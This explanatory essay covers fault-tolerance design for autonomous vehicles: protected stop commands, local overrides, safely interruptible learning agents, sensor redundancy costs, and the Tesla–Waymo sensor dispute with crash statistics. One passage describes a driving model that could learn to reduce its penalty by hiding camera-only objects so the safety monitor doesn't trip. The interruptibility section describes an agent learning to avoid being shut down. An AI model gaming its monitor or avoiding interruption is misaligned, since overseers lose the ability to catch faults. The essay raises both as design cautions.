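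Passwords cannot stop someone from disabling a self-driving car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A designer can reduce the harm by making the car's response milder. For example, a car that recognises a cone on its bonnet might call for help and move slowly to the kerb, if its other sensors can confirm that nobody is in the way. But a car that ignores objects on its bonnet could kill someone if the object is a person, so it is better to accept some vulnerability to pranks.

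Commands that arrive over a network are easier to protect. The vehicle can *authenticate* each one by checking a cryptographic signature to confirm who sent it. Each message also needs a counter or an expiry time, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine stop command and send it again later.

A stolen account would still pass the check, so the operator can add a *rate limit*. Suppose one account can stop at most 30 cars a minute in a fleet of 3,000. If the company needs ten minutes to notice an attack, the attacker stops 300 cars instead of the whole fleet. The same limit would spread a genuine fleet-wide shutdown over 100 minutes, which is too slow if the fault is dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to let a second authorised person lift the limit. The limit should never apply to the emergency button inside a car.

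An attacker can also do harm by blocking a connection. If every car stops when it loses its signal, a radio jammer can stop all the cars on a street. If cars ignore the loss, the jammer can keep a genuine stop command from reaching them. A car that responds to a lost signal by finishing its trip or driving to a parking place using its own sensors limits the damage in both cases.

A *local override* gives a person at the vehicle the final say. Almost anyone nearby should be able to stop a car, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a missed fault. Restarting the car or driving it away should require proof of authority, such as a key or code issued to the police. To help in an emergency, the override has to work quickly and without a network connection. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, July 2026) reported on proposed US standards intended to keep robotaxis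 from blocking emergency crews.

### When the component learns from the switch

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined a different problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions earn the most reward. If people keep interrupting it, the interruptions become part of its experience and can change what it learns.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching earns more, but when it rains, people shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Suppose fetching earns 10 points, sorting earns 6, and rain interrupts half of the trips outside. A trip then earns 5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted it to fetch boxes whenever the weather was dry.

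Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated future reward for taking action a in state s, let r be the reward just received, and let γ be a factor that discounts later rewards. Two common methods adjust their estimates towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ · max_a Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the system takes there. If a person forces that action, Sarsa includes its low value in the estimate for the step before. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so the forced one doesn't lower the estimate for the earlier choice. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, meaning that it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Sarsa is not, but they showed how to modify it so that it is.

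For most camera networks this doesn't matter. A network with fixed parameters learns nothing from being switched off, and one trained only to label pictures gets no reward for staying on. The result becomes relevant if a team retrains a driving model on records of its own trips. In the Neural Simplex tests, the penalty for unrecoverable commands taught the network to avoid the danger, as intended. Penalising the model each time the switch trips would be riskier, because the model could reduce the penalty by producing outputs that the monitor doesn't flag instead of by driving better. For instance, if the monitor compares the camera's object list with the lidar's, the model could reduce its penalty by leaving out objects that only the camera can see.

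## What does fault tolerance cost in performance?

Fault tolerance can reduce performance even when nothing fails. It requires extra sensors and computing, its checks add delay, and it sometimes lowers accuracy in normal conditions. The vehicle also has to drive cautiously while the fallback is active. This is the drawback most likely to become excessive, because it depends on how often the monitor trips by mistake.

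### Sensors and computing

Waymo's fifth-generation robotaxi had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The sixth generation has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, a 42 per cent cut in sensors according to Electrek. Waymo (2026) says its new 17-megapixel cameras can cover the car's surroundings with fewer units than 5- or 8-megapixel ones. It also says the new system costs less, but doesn't give a price.

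Besides their purchase price, extra sensors bring installation work, wiring, weight and a greater chance that some part will fail, according to ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026), an article on a talk by Waymo's Daniel Rosenband. If each sensor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, about nine cars a day in a fleet of 4,000 would have a failed sensor if each carried 23 sensors, compared with about three if each carried eight cameras. The cars with more sensors need more repairs, but a single failure is less likely to blind them.

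Fault tolerance can require little extra computing. Grace-BEV, which gives a detector a second route from camera images to its map, adds 1.2 million parameters to detectors that have between 40.8 and 90.2 million, an increase of 3 per cent at most. UniBEV, a rival, adds 31.9 million to a detector that has 40.8 million. A separate safety check adds to the computing load. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars run a second AI system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

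### Delay

The delays in this table range from negligible to serious. The first two are measurements, and the others follow from assumed designs:

| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Grace-BEV's extra layers | 0.05 ms | 0.5 mm |
| Slowest trip to the network and back in the pendulum test | 3.98 ms | 4 cm |
| Second detector that runs after the first | 41 ms | 0.4 m |
| Wait for a lidar that scans ten times a second | up to 100 ms | up to 1 m |
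| Wait for a third alarm in a row | 200 ms | 2 m |

Zhang and colleagues measured the first figure on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, so a vehicle's computer might take longer. The more important delays come from waiting, and those in the last two rows could use up 3 of the 10 metres that the example vehicle has to spare. But waiting for a third alarm also reduces false trips, which saves time elsewhere.

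### Cautious driving

Suppose the example vehicle normally drives at 10 metres per second and at 5 while the fallback is active. If f is the share of time it spends on the fallback, its average speed is

v = 10(1 − f) + 5f = 10 − 5f

If f is 2 per cent, the average is 9.9 metres per second, a loss of 1 per cent. If false trips raise f to 20 per cent, the average falls to 9, a loss of 10 per cent. (The loss is larger if 20 per cent is the share of the *distance*. The trip then takes 20 per cent longer, and the average speed falls by about 17 per cent.)

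Real faults rarely account for much of that time. The earlier monitor that waited for three alarms in a row made 45 false trips an hour, against about one real fault every three hours. If each trip slows the vehicle for 16 seconds, the costs are:

| Cause of trips | Trips per hour | Time on the fallback | Loss of average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults, one trip each | 0.36 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
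| False trips | 45 | 20% | 10% |
| False trips after a tenfold reduction | 4.5 | 2% | 1% |

Even after the reduction, false trips account for more than ten times as much lost speed as real faults. The time it takes to restore the network matters as much as the number of trips. If a strict background test kept the vehicle slow for a minute after each of the 45 trips, the vehicle would spend three-quarters of its time on the fallback.

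Desai and colleagues measured this kind of performance loss with their SOTER drone, which took 14 seconds to fly a course that the unverified controller alone flew in 10. But having fewer sensors can also make a vehicle drive more cautiously. When Tesla dropped radar from new cars in 2021, it limited its Autosteer function to 75 miles (121 kilometres) an hour and required a longer following distance, according to The Truth About Cars' *Stuck in Reverse?* (2021).

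### Accuracy when nothing is wrong

A network trained to cope with missing sensors might be expected to do worse when all of them work. Grace-BEV did slightly better. It raised the mAP of three detectors with both sensors working by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.4 points. Yet modality dropout alone cut the score of one of them, BEVFusion-MIT, by almost 11 points. Zhang and colleagues' tests of the separate parts help to explain the difference:

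| Version of BEVFusion-MIT | mAP with both sensors | mAP without lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no dropout | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| Dropout only | 56.1 | 12.1 |
| Dropout and router | 67.2 | 28.5 |
| Dropout and gate | 67.5 | 15.5 |
| Dropout, router and gate, trained in stages | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| Dropout, router and gate, trained all at once | 41.6 | 4.8 |

The original detector merges camera and lidar data the same way for every input. With dropout, the same layers have to handle full data, missing lidar and missing cameras, so they probably learn a compromise that suits none of these cases well. A router or gate lets the network change how it merges the data when a sensor is missing.

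The design's performance also depends on the training method. When the team trained everything at once (last row), the detector scored far below the original, even with both sensors working. Staged training avoids this by starting with a camera network that already works.

Some of the 1.4-point gain may come from that extra camera training and have little to do with robustness. The 0.4-point gain is small enough that another training run might not reproduce it. Despite its many extra parameters, UniBEV scored 63.2 with both sensors, 3.7 points below BEVFusion-MIT. The effect of robust training on accuracy therefore varies between networks, and a team has to measure it on its own.

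### Tesla's case against radar

Tesla dropped radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in North America in May 2021, and from the Model S and Model X in February 2022, according to Motor Authority. It also turned off the radar in older cars. Elon Musk's main argument was about noise. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*, he wrote that cameras supply far more data per second than radar, which has to improve the signal-to-noise ratio enough to justify its complexity. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a later post in which he said vision had become so good that radar made the ratio worse. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough.

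Whether a noisy sensor does harm depends on how the software uses it. Suppose the camera network's distance estimates have a standard deviation of 1 metre and the radar's 3 metres, with independent errors and no bias. If the camera's weight is w, the merged estimate has a variance of

σ² = w² · 1² + (1 − w)² · 3²

A plain average (w = 0.5) has a standard deviation of 1.6 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. The best weight, 0.9, gives 0.95 metres, which is slightly better than the camera alone. On a clear day, then, Musk could be right that radar adds little or does harm. If fog raises the camera's standard deviation to 10 metres and leaves the radar's at 3, the merged estimate has a standard deviation of 9 metres if the weight stays at 0.9, and 2.9 metres if the weight is adjusted to suit the fog. Radar is therefore most useful when the camera is poor, provided the software recognises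 this.

Musk also claimed in 2025 that conflicts between sensors can make a car less safe, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. Removing the radar does prevent unnecessary braking caused by false radar echoes, but it doesn't correct the camera's errors, and the car loses one way to detect them.

Zhang and colleagues' weather tests partly support both sides. In the second-heaviest simulated snow, BEVFusion-MIT scored 7.0 with cameras and lidar, while a detector that used only lidar scored 11.9. Adding a bad sensor to a good one can therefore worsen detection, as Musk says, though here the cameras were probably the bad sensor. In the darkest simulated night, BEVFusion-MIT scored 62.1, the lidar-only detector 56.3 and a camera-only detector 2.0. The camera-only detector was a research model that scored just 34.3 in clear conditions, so these figures don't predict how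 a Tesla would do.

A second sensor also introduces new faults. If a knock turns the lidar 5 degrees out of line with the camera, an object 20 metres away appears 1.7 metres to one side. The monitor may then flag both sensors because their readings differ, even though both still work.

### Waymo's case for three types of sensor

Waymo argues that each type of sensor measures something the others measure badly. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures shape and distance, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo (2024) says its sixth-generation system has fewer sensors but keeps the redundancy that safety requires. This is a sensible way to save money, because removing one of several similar cameras raises the risk of common-cause failures much less than removing the only radar would.

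According to ASCII.jp, Rosenband accepted that a camera-only system can achieve results early, but said that its progress then flattens out. He argued that it is hard to go from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent reliability with cameras alone, which means cutting failures from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. In August 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, released footage of children and dogs running on dark roads, in which lidar tracked them clearly while the cameras struggled, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Waymo chose the clips, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

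Sterling Anderson, General Motors' chief product officer and a former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme, agrees with Waymo. In an October 2026 interview summarised in Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*, he called the camera-only approach almost dogmatic and pointed out that radar measures relative speed directly. GM plans to sell a car with cameras, radar and lidar in 2028, so he has a commercial interest too.

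### Where the two companies stand in late 2026

Tesla has gone further with cameras alone. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The US regulator opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified them (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The separate investigation of glare and fog concerns cars with a driver, who can take over if the cameras fail, whereas a Cybercab passenger can't.

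Darkness still limits Tesla's robotaxis. The Austin service opened in June 2025 with hours from 6 a.m. to midnight, but Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m. and has since extended it to 11. Musk said that the main obstacle to longer hours was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. Waymo's cars can run around the clock. If Tesla's service still starts at 6 a.m., its cars can work 17 hours a day, and this lost time is also a cost of cautious operation. (Extra sensors don't prevent every such accident. A Waymo car has reportedly run over a cat.)

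Waymo began operating its sixth-generation system without drivers in 2026 and has a fleet of about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Neither company has changed its position on sensors.

### Why the crash rates don't settle it

Each company publishes figures in which its cars are much safer than human drivers:

| | Tesla, FSD (Supervised) | Waymo |
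|---|---|---|
| Who handles a failure | A human driver who has to supervise | The car's own software |
| Roads | Highways and other roads | Surface streets in five areas |
| Published rate | One major collision per 5.3 million miles | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles |
| Human baseline | One per 660,000 miles, the US average | 3.77 per million miles, adjusted to the areas where Waymo drives |

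Tesla's figures, reported by Electrek, measure the software and driver together, so if the driver prevents a crash after the cameras miss something, those miles still count as safe. The baseline is also doubtful. Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that it reflects cars more than 12 years old. Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that Tesla compared its own crashes with airbag deployments to federal figures for a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Tesla acknowledges that its method involves unavoidable assumptions but maintains that the improvement is real.

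Tesla has also published European evidence to support an application for approval across the EU. Its main claim is 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*). Tesla's *Article 39* adds more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests without a collision caused by FSD. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at the US average rate a driver would have about 1.2 major collisions over that distance, and would have none about 30 per cent of the time.

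Waymo's evidence is stronger because nobody sits behind the wheel and others can check much of the data. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human baseline over 271.3 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, analysed about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, the rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Some critics argue that comparing Waymo's cars with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

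Either fleet can look safer in a direct comparison, depending on which airbag deployments are counted. Counting crashes in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle, Waymo has 0.29 per million miles, or one per 3.4 million miles, which looks worse than Tesla's one per 5.3 million. Counting only airbags in the Waymo car, the rate is 0.05, or one per 20 million miles, which looks much better than Tesla's. Crash rates also vary by location. In Waymo's baseline, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo (2023) said that a meaningful comparison between automated systems has to account for such differences in driving.

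Even a fair comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the fleets also differ in software, maps and remote support. A better test would compare similar cars with and without radar, on the same roads and with the same software, but none of these published figures comes from such a test.

### What to measure before adding a second channel

A designer can install the second channel in some test vehicles and record its output without letting it control anything. People then label the recordings, because comparing the two channels won't reveal an obstacle that both miss.

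The first quantity to measure is the overlap of errors, which is the share of the camera network's misses that the second channel also misses. Suppose that in 1,000 hours the camera network misses eight obstacles that could have led to a crash, and the second channel misses two of the same eight. The overlap is 25 per cent, but with only eight cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent. The team needs many more misses, perhaps from staged tests, before it can rely on the estimate.

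The false-trip rate determines whether the second channel prevents more harm than it causes. If, as before, a missed fault causes 1,000 units of harm and a false trip causes 10, catching six of the eight obstacles prevents 6,000 units in 1,000 hours. Over the same period, 600 false trips, or one every hour and 40 minutes, would cause as much harm. At 45 false trips an hour, they would cause 75 times as much harm as the second channel prevents.

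If the vehicle instead slows down only a little, with a penalty of 1 unit per trip, it can tolerate six false trips an hour. The team must then measure the time spent degraded, because six trips of 16 seconds add up to 96 seconds an hour and lower the average speed by 1.3 per cent. The loss grows in proportion if the vehicle takes longer to restore the network than the team assumed.

The harm per trip depends on traffic, so the team should record how hard the vehicle would have braked and how close the next vehicle was. Waymo's data suggest that this deserves attention, because front-to-rear collisions are its largest group of injury crashes, with 88 cases, and show the smallest improvement over human drivers, at 48 per cent. The published totals don't show in how many of these the Waymo car was hit from behind, or how many followed needless braking.
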